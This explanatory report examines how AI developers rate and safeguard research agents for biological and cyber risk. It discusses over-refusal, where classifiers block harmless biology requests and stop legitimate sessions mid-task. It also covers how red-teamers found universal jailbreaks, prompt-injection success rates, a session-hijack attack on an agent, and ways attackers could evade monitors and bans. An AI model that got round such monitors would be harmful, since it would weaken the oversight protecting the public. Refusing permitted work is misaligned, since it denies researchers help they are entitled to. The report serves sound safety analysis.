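For cybersecurity, Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro a web search tool. The model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. This put it above the alert threshold, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached. A challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 75 attempts, which is even more generous than OpenAI's pass@12, which allows 12 attempts.

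The rise from 6 to 11 doesn't show how much searching helped, because Gemini 3 Pro, the only model with the search tool, was also stronger and had other new tools and longer runs. Google DeepMind warns that these changes rule out a strict comparison.

The company decided that Gemini 3 Pro was below the critical level because it solved none of a newer set of 13 challenges from start to finish. Each challenge simulated a complete attack. Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at hacking but also remained between the alert threshold and the critical level.

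### How the agent compares with its base model

Google has published ordinary benchmark scores for Gemini 3 Pro both as a model and as a research agent. Readers can therefore compare the two on harmless tasks, though Google's safety tests lack such a comparison. The table also includes two later base models. BrowseComp tests whether a system can find information that is hard to locate online.

| System | Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Humanity's Last Exam, with search | BrowseComp |
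| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.5% | 45.8% | 59.2% |
| Gemini Deep Research on Gemini 3 Pro | — | 46.4% | 59.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 51.4% | 85.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.5% | 45.5% | 65.8% |

Giving Gemini 3 Pro search and code tools raised its score on Humanity's Last Exam by 8.3 points. Turning it into Deep Research added only another 0.6 points. The exam has about 2,500 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1 point, and the 0.6-point gain could easily be chance. The two BrowseComp scores are identical, perhaps because Google reported one result twice.

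If hazardous biology works the same way, testing the base model with search would capture most of what the agent can do, but testing it offline would miss much of it. The missing search setting in Google's CBRN tests therefore matters.

But both benchmarks ask for short answers. Google also trained Deep Research to make fewer things up and write better reports, which could matter to someone planning a long project without affecting these scores. The result may not apply to other agents either. On the medical questions Wang and colleagues used, turning a base model into Tongyi DeepResearch added about 7 points even with search off. Gemini 3 Pro may have gained less because it was already good at searching.

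Changing the base model made a much larger difference than building the agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out three months after Gemini 3 Pro and scored 27 points higher on BrowseComp. A safety result for a research agent can therefore go out of date quickly if the developer replaces its base model.

### Whether a model's rating covers the agent

Developers have a reasonable case for relying on the base model's rating. The agent gets most of its scientific knowledge and reasoning from that model, and developers can apply the same refusal training and filters to both. Testing every product separately would also take experts away from testing new models.

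Google DeepMind's procedure provides some protection if the agent is slightly more capable. Its alert thresholds create a safety buffer, so that a model below the threshold should not reach the critical level before the next round of tests. Suppose the base model scores *s*, the alert threshold is *A*, the critical level is *C*, and turning the model into an agent adds *δ*. If *s* is below *A*, the agent will remain below *C* as long as:

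*δ* < *C* − *A*

In biology, Gemini 3 Pro's rating would therefore cover Deep Research unless the agent added a great deal of capability. The argument doesn't work for cybersecurity, where the model had already passed the alert threshold and used up part of the buffer. Outsiders can't calculate the buffer in either domain, because Google DeepMind bases its decision on expert judgement as well as scores.

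Google also reassesses a later version of a model if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. It may run its automated benchmarks after any new round of training, possibly including the training for Deep Research. Google may have checked the agent this way and found nothing that required a full assessment, but it has not published such a check.

One objection is that further training can change how a model behaves as well as what it can do. An expert quoted by Fortune criticised Google for not publishing results for versions of its models fine-tuned for coding or cybersecurity, because these can behave very differently from the base model. OpenAI gave deep research extra safety training specific to browsing.

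Agents also work for longer. Haas and Basu Mallick report significant gains when Google's agent performs more searches and reasoning steps, and OpenAI had found similar gains with deep research. So a brief test of the base model could miss some of the agent's ability.

More computing time doesn't always help. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3.1 Pro's hacking skills with Deep Think, a mode that lets the model reason for longer, and saw no sign of higher capability even at high levels of computation. But a research agent also spends its time reading new sources, so this result is better evidence about hacking than about biology tasks that depend on published literature.

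Differences in tools are harder to dismiss. Google's 2026 agents can combine the open web with proprietary data, according to The Decoder's *Google launches Deep Research and Deep Research Max agents*. A customer could connect one to subscription journals or a company's laboratory records, and a test using only the public web would not measure what the agent could do with them. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on AI safety, describes a larger change, in which agents may increasingly coordinate several specialised biological tools across a project, from planning experiments to automating laboratory work. The Forum warns that this could make biological capabilities more accessible and more sophisticated.

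Some results for base models come from tests of versions that preceded the final one. Google DeepMind ran its full CBRN tests on a "similar earlier version" of Gemini 3 Pro and only limited checks on the final one. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes tests of a near-final version. Applying such results to an agent requires assuming both that the final model resembles the one tested and that the agent resembles the final model.

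On balance, a model's rating is a good guide to what the agent knows, but a weaker one to what it can do over a long task with unfamiliar sources. To check whether the rating applies to the agent without repeating every test, developers could run the agent on the questions most likely to benefit from literature searches, as SecureBio did with ChatGPT agent, and publish the results beside the base model's results with the same web access.

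### When OpenAI moved deep research to GPT-5.2

OpenAI relied on this assumption in February 2026, when it moved deep research to GPT-5.2. It does not appear to have published a system card for the new version.

The original card is a poor substitute for one covering the 2026 agent. The 2025 agent scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam with browsing and Python, well below GPT-5.2's score with no tools. Developers don't always run this exam under the same conditions, but the gap is too large to treat the two agents as equivalent. The 2025 agent's low scores, such as 28% on ProtocolQA, are not evidence that the 2026 agent would also do badly.

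OpenAI may not have had to run new tests, because version 2 of its Preparedness Framework does not require them for every update. The company already treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology. If the same protections covered deep research, the policy would have required more only if the new agent approached Critical.

This is a defensible way to choose safeguards, but it doesn't measure the effect of searching. A High rating covers a wide range of abilities, so an agent could become much more helpful to a novice without its rating changing. For the version on GPT-5.2, readers have no scores with and without browsing to compare.

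Since then, the product has become harder to match to a system card. OpenAI's help page does not name the current model, so even readers who accept that the base model's rating covers the agent have to guess which rating applies.

Google's documentation also leaves it unclear which model Deep Research runs on. It lists Gemini 3.1 Pro for the December 2025 preview, but that model did not come out until February 2026, and the launch announcement names Gemini 3 Pro. Google may have replaced the model and kept the old label. The agent could also now be running on a newer model, such as Gemini 4 Carbon, which Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* on 10 November.

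### Results that came after the product

OpenAI published results for its original deep research agent in a system card on 25 February 2025, 23 days after Pro subscribers got access. Until then, OpenAI had announced the agent's Medium rating but had not published the evidence for it.

OpenAI had planned to publish the card when it widened access. In the card, the company said it had carried out its safety tests and governance reviews before the Pro launch.

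That answers only part of the objection, because nobody outside OpenAI could examine the results while the first customers were using the product. Limiting access to people who paid $200 a month reduced the number of users but would not stop a determined attacker. Publishing the card late also delayed its warning about how close OpenAI's models were to helping novices.

OpenAI published the ChatGPT agent card on the day it released the product, which shows that a developer can finish the tests and the document before launch. But reports on products other than deep research were also delayed. Fortune (2025) reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and still had not published a safety report on 9 April. Critics said this broke commitments Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because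 it did not consider the model a frontier one.

That last reason would leave a large gap if companies applied it to agents. A company could say that a research agent is not a new frontier model because it uses a model that already has a card, even if the agent has new training and tools.

Outside reviewers also tend to compare models. *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compares what seven developers had disclosed by July 2025. It covers one model from each, including OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3. It rates Anthropic's disclosures on biology and chemistry as highly detailed and Google DeepMind's as moderately detailed, and it records no tests for DeepSeek's R1. A developer can do well in such a comparison without publishing anything about its research agent.

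## Safeguards, from refusal training to monitoring every search

A developer that applies its base model's rating to a research agent also relies on the safeguards that come with that rating. OpenAI's safeguards changed considerably between its two cards. In February 2025, it could release deep research because the agent tested below High. In July, it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, so its case for releasing a product depended for the first time on the safeguards working.

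### Refusals and filters in February 2025

OpenAI first filtered deep research's training data to remove sensitive content that could help someone develop CBRN weapons. It then trained the agent to refuse prohibited requests, partly through deliberative alignment, a safety training method that teaches a reasoning model to apply the company's policies. It also added a blocklist, ran classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) and filters on the agent's output, and monitored for abuse after release.

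OpenAI was concerned that an agent with web access might give details that its other models would not. One outside tester, for example, used deep research to identify the social media and communication channels of a group with a history of promoting violence.

The table gives the share of answers that were safe, except in the last row, which gives the share of harmless requests that the model did not refuse. A dash means OpenAI reported no score.

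| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini | Deep research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard prohibited requests | 0.98 | 0.99 | — | 0.97 |
| Harder prohibited requests | 0.80 | — | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| StrongReject, a public set of jailbreaks | 0.89 | 0.99 | — | 0.93 |
| Hardest examples from testing o3-mini | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Risky advice, such as planning an attack | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
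| Harmless requests that sound dangerous | 0.71 | 0.79 | — | 0.86 |

Deep research did better than GPT-4o on four of the five safety tests, though it usually trailed o1. It also refused fewer harmless requests than either. These scores give little sign that training a model to browse made it easier to misuse.

The StrongReject score of 0.93 is an average over all the jailbreaks in the set. It could mean that every jailbreak works 7% of the time, or that 7% of them work every time. The second would be much worse, because an attacker would use the ones that work. OpenAI could have reported a stricter measure covering only the most effective tenth of jailbreaks, but it chose the average because the stricter measure is more sensitive to grading errors.

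The score of 0.50 comes from conversations that testers had selected because those conversations had gotten past o3-mini's safeguards. The conversations covered subjects such as crime, self-harm and hate, not biological weapons. The result shows that skilled people could still get unsafe answers from the agent, but not how often they would succeed in biology.

The released agent scored 0% on the long-form threat questions about stages that involve physical work, because it refused to answer them. It still scored 55% on virology troubleshooting, only 7 points below the version without the final safety training. Refusal training had stopped it from answering questions that were plainly about creating a threat, but left most of its laboratory advice available.

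### The threat model behind the July safeguards

For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI worked with biosecurity experts to describe who might misuse it and where AI would help them most. They focused on two dangers. The first, which defines High capability, was that the agent could help novices acquire, or create and use, known biological threats. The second was that it could help experts create, modify or use known threats. The biosecurity experts raised the second danger during this work, and OpenAI also addressed it before launch.

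The group then divided making a weapon into steps. It called a step critical if an attacker could not skip it, several kinds of attacker would have to take it, and AI could help a lot with it. Safeguards are most valuable at these steps because an attacker who fails there will lose a great deal of time or give up.

OpenAI concluded that an attacker would have to question the agent persistently for weeks or months. Much of its later reasoning depends on this, because a long effort gives the company time to notice and ban the user. But a research agent could shorten that effort. The experts who tested ChatGPT agent thought it might reduce days of research to minutes. The laboratory work would take just as long, but OpenAI might have fewer conversations to detect.

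### Three categories of biology

Much of the relevant knowledge is "dual-use", meaning it can be used in medicine as well as to cause harm. OpenAI sorted biological content into three categories and used these categories to train the agent, run its monitors and select accounts for human review.

| Category | Content | Response to ordinary users | Response to vetted users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
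| Biological weaponization | Help that is unlikely to have a legitimate use | Refusal | Refusal |
| High-risk dual use | Help that makes a real difference to designing, modifying, growing or deploying a self-replicating agent | General answers only | Detailed answers |
| Low-risk dual use | General explanations that would not directly enable laboratory work | Normal answers | Normal answers |

Teran compares the categories to the red, yellow and green of a traffic light in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The yellow category causes the most difficulty because it includes work on vaccines and medicines. OpenAI acknowledges that experts do not fully agree on where the category's boundaries should lie.

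### Training and two layers of monitoring

OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse all requests in the weaponization category and never to give detailed, actionable help with high-risk dual-use topics. It tested this training on two sets of difficult prompts. When people with biosafety-related PhDs tried to extract prohibited information, the agent responded safely 87.9% of the time, compared with 77.9% for o4-mini, which OpenAI did not treat as High. On a filtered set of hazardous prompts resembling real traffic, the figures were 96.9% and 90.5%.

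Because some unsafe answers still got past this training, OpenAI added a two-tier monitoring system. A fast classifier first checks whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning model decides which of the three categories the content belongs to, if any, and therefore whether the user may see it. The system scans all of the agent's traffic (the user's messages, the agent's calls to external tools and the final output), so it can catch hazardous searches as well as hazardous reports.

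OpenAI measured each tier's recall, the share of relevant content it catches, and its precision, the share of flagged content that is relevant.

| Monitor | Task | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Topic classifier | Separate biology from other subjects | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Separate dangerous help from other biology | 83.8% | 64.7% |

OpenAI set the topic classifier's threshold for recall of at least 95%, accepting more false alarms so that the classifier would miss less.

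Further measures deal with misuse that gets past these safeguards. Automated systems and human reviewers, including experts on biological threats, scan conversations for misuse. OpenAI can ban users, tries to stop them from returning under other accounts, and may inform the police in extreme cases. A rapid repair team investigates reported jailbreaks, reproduces them, patches the monitors and decides whether the model needs retraining. OpenAI also pays selected researchers who find a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards for many different harmful requests.

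These safeguards protect the product but not the model. Anyone who stole a helpful-only version could run it without monitors or bans, so OpenAI also lists access controls for its models as a safeguard.

### How much could get through

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how well these layers work together. Dangerous content reaches the reasoning monitor only if the topic classifier has flagged it, so the share that the two tiers catch between them is:

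0.960 × 0.838 ≈ 0.80

If training already makes 87.9% of responses safe, the share of hazardous requests that still produce a harmful answer for the user is:

(1 − 0.879) × (1 − 0.804) ≈ 0.024

About 2.4% would get through. With the 96.9% from the prompts that resemble real traffic, the share would be 0.6%.

Both figures combine results from separate tests, so neither measures the whole system. OpenAI tested the refusal training on hazardous prompts, the topic classifier on ordinary traffic with computer-generated labels, and the reasoning monitor on hard cases labelled by biology experts. Those cases included jailbreaks that had evaded an earlier version of the monitor, so its recall on typical misuse may be higher than 83.8%. The topic classifier may also recognise hazardous biology more easily than the average biology passage. But attackers can invent methods that these tests don't cover.

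The multiplication also assumes the layers fail independently, but a request that disguises its purpose well enough to get past the training may be more likely to get past the monitor. If the monitor missed every harmful answer that got past the training, 12.1% would reach the user, and if it caught them all and made its mistakes on other content, none would. The published scores are compatible with any figure in that range.

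An attacker's attempts are not independent, because the attacker would learn from failures. Even if each attempt had a separate 2.4% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 91% of the time. A person who found a universal jailbreak could succeed with nearly every request, whatever the average success rate had been before.

### What outside testers found

OpenAI gave early versions of ChatGPT agent and its safeguards to 16 testers with biosafety-related PhDs. They submitted 110 sets of conversations they considered unsafe and 69 more they thought deserved review. Of these 179 submissions, 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI says that before release it either fixed the cause or decided on review that its policy allowed the content.

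The testers submitted only conversations they thought worth reporting, and OpenAI does not say how many attempts they made in total, so the result does not mean that 9% of attacks succeeded.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 40 hours over two weeks on similar tests. It found three partial weaknesses, each bypassing some but not all layers of defence. It warned that the safeguards rely heavily on monitoring the agent while it reasons and uses tools, which could become a single point of failure. But it considered this monitoring more robust than checking only the final answer. It concluded that ChatGPT agent seemed more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested similarly.

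The UK's AISI began by testing o3 with an older set of safeguards. Over four rounds of testing and repair, it found seven universal jailbreaks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched all seven, but when the card was published it had not yet shared the updated system with AISI for further testing. The patches therefore don't show how hard it would have been to find an eighth.

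Unlike an ordinary attacker, AISI could read OpenAI's policies and the monitor models' reasoning. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) adds that the company had switched off bans for the testers. By September, AISI had submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. Some concerned the product's configuration, which had let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation, and testing only the model would have missed these problems.

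AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger during the work. Near the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. AISI expected these warnings would eventually get a real attacker banned.

### Persistent attackers and bans

Teran praised OpenAI for treating the agent as High without waiting for definitive evidence, for publishing a detailed card and for planning to monitor the product continuously. She called the approach an industry-leading example, but thought the real test would be how the protections performed in use. She asked how well they would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers for wider access, and how quickly it could detect and stop an attacker.

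OpenAI's case for its safeguards is weakest against persistent attackers. The company reports results for individual prompts and from limited expert testing, but the danger comes from someone who keeps trying. OpenAI argues that such a person would trigger warnings and lose access. A ban protects much less if the user can open another account.

The earlier figures give a rough idea of how much bans could matter. If the monitors flag 80% of hazardous requests, 2.4% produce a harmful answer, and OpenAI closes an account after the first flag, an attacker would lose about 34 accounts for each harmful answer. That would deter most people if new accounts were hard to get, but not someone who could create them easily. An attacker who found a universal jailbreak might have to take those losses only once.

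OpenAI tested its enforcement by sending two days of outside testers' traffic through the review process. The system put every active tester into the queue for high-risk accounts, and staff banned them. This shows that the process can identify people who ask many hazardous questions in a short time. It is weaker evidence that the process would catch someone who spreads a few questions over several months and several accounts. AISI's tests don't show whether it would either, because bans were switched off and AISI had no need to avoid them.

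Bans may be worthwhile even if they don't stop the most capable attackers. The High threshold concerns novices, who are less likely to develop a new jailbreak and more likely to give themselves away. The resourceful, persistent novice who worried OpenAI's experts is harder to stop.

### Problems peculiar to research agents

A chatbot's monitor can usually judge a single question and its answer. A research agent divides one request into many searches, and each may look harmless. Dangerous content may appear only when the agent combines the results, so a check on the final report can catch content that checks on individual searches would miss.

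A user can defeat this safeguard by doing the final step alone. OpenAI recognises that someone could combine harmless pieces of information from separate sessions. It considered the risk low because of its novice study, but that study used one-hour quizzes, which are a poor test of such a slow effort. Reviewing a whole account would be more useful than checking each answer, if the user stays on one account.

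OpenAI dealt with a similar problem in February, when it wanted to stop deep research from assembling profiles of private individuals. On 200 artificial test prompts, the released agent followed its privacy policy 98% of the time, compared with 78% for a version described as "rails free". Safeguards can therefore reduce harmful aggregation, at least when the request names its target, but a request for scattered scientific facts may contain no such clue.

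Blocklists also help less in biology than they might elsewhere. OpenAI stops ChatGPT agent from visiting certain sites associated with illegal or harmful activity. But SecureBio's questions about obscure publications show that useful information can appear in the ordinary scientific literature, and a company can't block that literature without making the agent useless for research.

Another problem is that users can watch the agent work. OpenAI acknowledges that prohibited information might appear briefly in a summary of the agent's reasoning or in its visible actions, even if the monitor later blocks the final answer. OpenAI expects this text to contain too little detail to do much harm. That may be true of instructions, but a list of the obscure papers the agent opened could be useful even without further detail.

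The pages an agent reads can also contain malicious instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. In the February tests, text attacks changed the pre-mitigation model's answers in 1.5–4% of cases and the released agent's in 0.5% or fewer. Attacks that included images worked in up to 18.5% of cases before the final safety training and 2.6% after it. In July, CAISI found a more serious weakness in ChatGPT agent. An attacker could combine two software flaws with an attack on the agent itself to take control of the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the weakness within one business day. Such attacks mainly threaten the user, but they also weaken bans, because OpenAI would trace misuse through another person's account to that person instead of the attacker.

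### The cost to legitimate science

A system that avoids missing dangerous requests will also block many harmless ones. About 35% of what the reasoning monitor flagged in its test set was not dangerous. In real traffic the proportion is probably much higher, because few biologists are trying to make weapons. If one biology conversation in 1,000 sought dangerous help, and the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of the others, about 12 of every 13 flagged conversations would be harmless.

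The biosafety experts who tested ChatGPT agent also reported 25 cases in which it seemed too cautious in safe conversations. OpenAI accepted this because it preferred refusing harmless requests to giving dangerous help. It planned a trusted access programme for scientists in fields such as biodefence and would consider each applicant's security and intended use. Approved users could get detailed answers to dual-use questions, but the system would still block requests in the weaponization category.

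The programme reduces the safeguards' burden on scientific research but creates another way for information to leak. OpenAI acknowledges that the safety of the whole system now depends partly on its customers' safety and security controls. It considers the added risk minimal because of its vetting and strict conditions.

### Four checkpoints instead of one

A developer could also place different checks at different stages of the research. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety*, built a system of this kind called DeepResearchGuard. It has four checkpoints:

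- **Input:** a language model classifies the user's request and rates its severity from 1 to 3.
- **Plan:** it checks whether the proposed research is safe and sensibly organised.
- **Research:** it looks for malicious sources and scores each one for helpfulness, authority and timeliness.
- **Output:** it checks the finished report for unsafe content and scores its quality.

At the input and output checkpoints, the system stops the process at severity 3, and at lower levels it rewrites the text and continues. At the plan stage, it can also prompt for a new plan. It becomes stricter if severity rises from one stage to the next, which could help when a request looks harmless at first and its purpose becomes clear in the plan.

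The researchers tested the system on 828 harmful and harmless requests with five language models. It raised the defence success rate by an average of 16.53 percentage points and wrongly refused about 6% of harmless requests. Without it, four of the models had wrongly refused 13–16%, so the extra checks did not simply make those agents refuse more. With GPT-4o, the rate of wrong refusals rose from 4% to 6%.

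The table shows the results as the researchers added each check to an agent based on o4-mini. Most of the improvement came from the input check.

| Checks in use | Defence success | Unnecessary refusals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.41% | 13.73% |
| Input | 45.06% | 6.39% |
| Input and plan | 48.43% | 6.51% |
| Input, plan and research | 50.12% | 6.75% |
| All four | 53.73% | 6.51% |

The order of the checks partly explains this pattern. The input check runs first, so requests that both it and a later check would stop count only toward the input check. Removing one check at a time from the full system would better show how much each contributes.

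The absolute scores are low. Even with GPT-5 running the checks, the best result was 62.53%, meaning the defence failed in more than a third of cases. These figures cannot be compared with OpenAI's because the tests differ and the 828 requests include badly formatted and oversized ones as well as dangerous ones.

The checks were weakest at the stages where a research agent differs most from a chatbot. When screening sources, the best model detected 35% of cases and o4-mini detected 12%. At the output stage, where scattered findings come together, the models missed 41–61% of unsafe content. They missed only 10–15% when checking research plans, although one model wrongly flagged 58% of acceptable plans. This suggests that checking the plan is a promising way to find a hazardous purpose that isn't clear from individual searches.

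Huang and colleagues designed the system both to prevent misuse and to protect report quality and honest users, and these aims can conflict. When a decision is uncertain, the system prompts the user to confirm or change it, and the user can mark content as safe. This is sensible for unreliable sources, but an attacker could approve their own dangerous request. A developer worried about weapons would have to send uncertain cases to its own reviewers instead.

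### Access tiers in 2026

By 2026, developers relied more on giving different users different levels of access. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, it used a two-tier monitor like the one for biology to restrict help with cyberattacks. People outside its Trusted Access for Cyber programme could not use the model for some advanced work, such as large-scale searches for software flaws. Verified defenders could apply for permission. OpenAI had also added milder responses than banning an account, such as closer monitoring or stricter blocking.

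Universal jailbreaks were still possible, and AISI found one for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert work. It produced prohibited content for every malicious query OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI changed the safeguards, but AISI could not check whether the final ones worked because the version it received had a configuration problem.

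In biology, experts could still get past GPT-5.5's training with sustained effort. OpenAI says the final safeguards blocked all the serious biological jailbreaks that its testers had found and verified. That check is necessary, but any developer can block attacks it already knows about. AISI's six hours better indicate how long it might take to find a new jailbreak, at least in cybersecurity and for similarly skilled people.

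Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes one model released under two names. The general public got Fable 5 in June, with safeguards that passed risky requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed. Anthropic said that Fable's safeguards took effect in less than 5% of sessions on average.

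That average was misleading for biologists. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because its tests showed that the model could give a malicious actor significant help unavailable elsewhere. That is more definite than anything OpenAI has said about ChatGPT agent or GPT-6 Astra. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that harmless requests triggered the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task. Such an interruption is especially disruptive when an agent has already been researching for many minutes.

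In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules its classifier uses to separate permitted from restricted biology, and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, this reduced the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, by about 85%. People could get more help with symptoms, laboratory results and clinical work. But Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, so, as Anthropic acknowledged, professional biologists could not yet use Fable 5 for their research.

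Unlike a refusal, passing a request to a weaker model still gives the user an answer. If the user jailbreaks that model, the harm is limited to what it can do. The classifier is still critical, because any hazardous request it misses goes to the stronger model.

Tightening a safeguard can also affect users doing harmless work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says that a new cybersecurity classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

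On 9 November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Like the 5.1 versions before them, they share one underlying model. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable's cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow the company to offer it to everyone. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes.

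*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before. Both can be true, because a more precise classifier can block fewer harmless requests without missing more dangerous ones. To confirm that the safeguards are as strong, outsiders would need to see how both versions performed on the same hazardous requests.

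A research agent built on Mythos 5.2 would have the same underlying knowledge as one built on Fable 5.2, but it could answer questions that Fable's safeguards block. Testing the shared model can show what both agents can do. How much of that capability a dangerous person could use depends on Fable's classifiers, which organisations Anthropic approves for Mythos, and how well those organisations protect their accounts.
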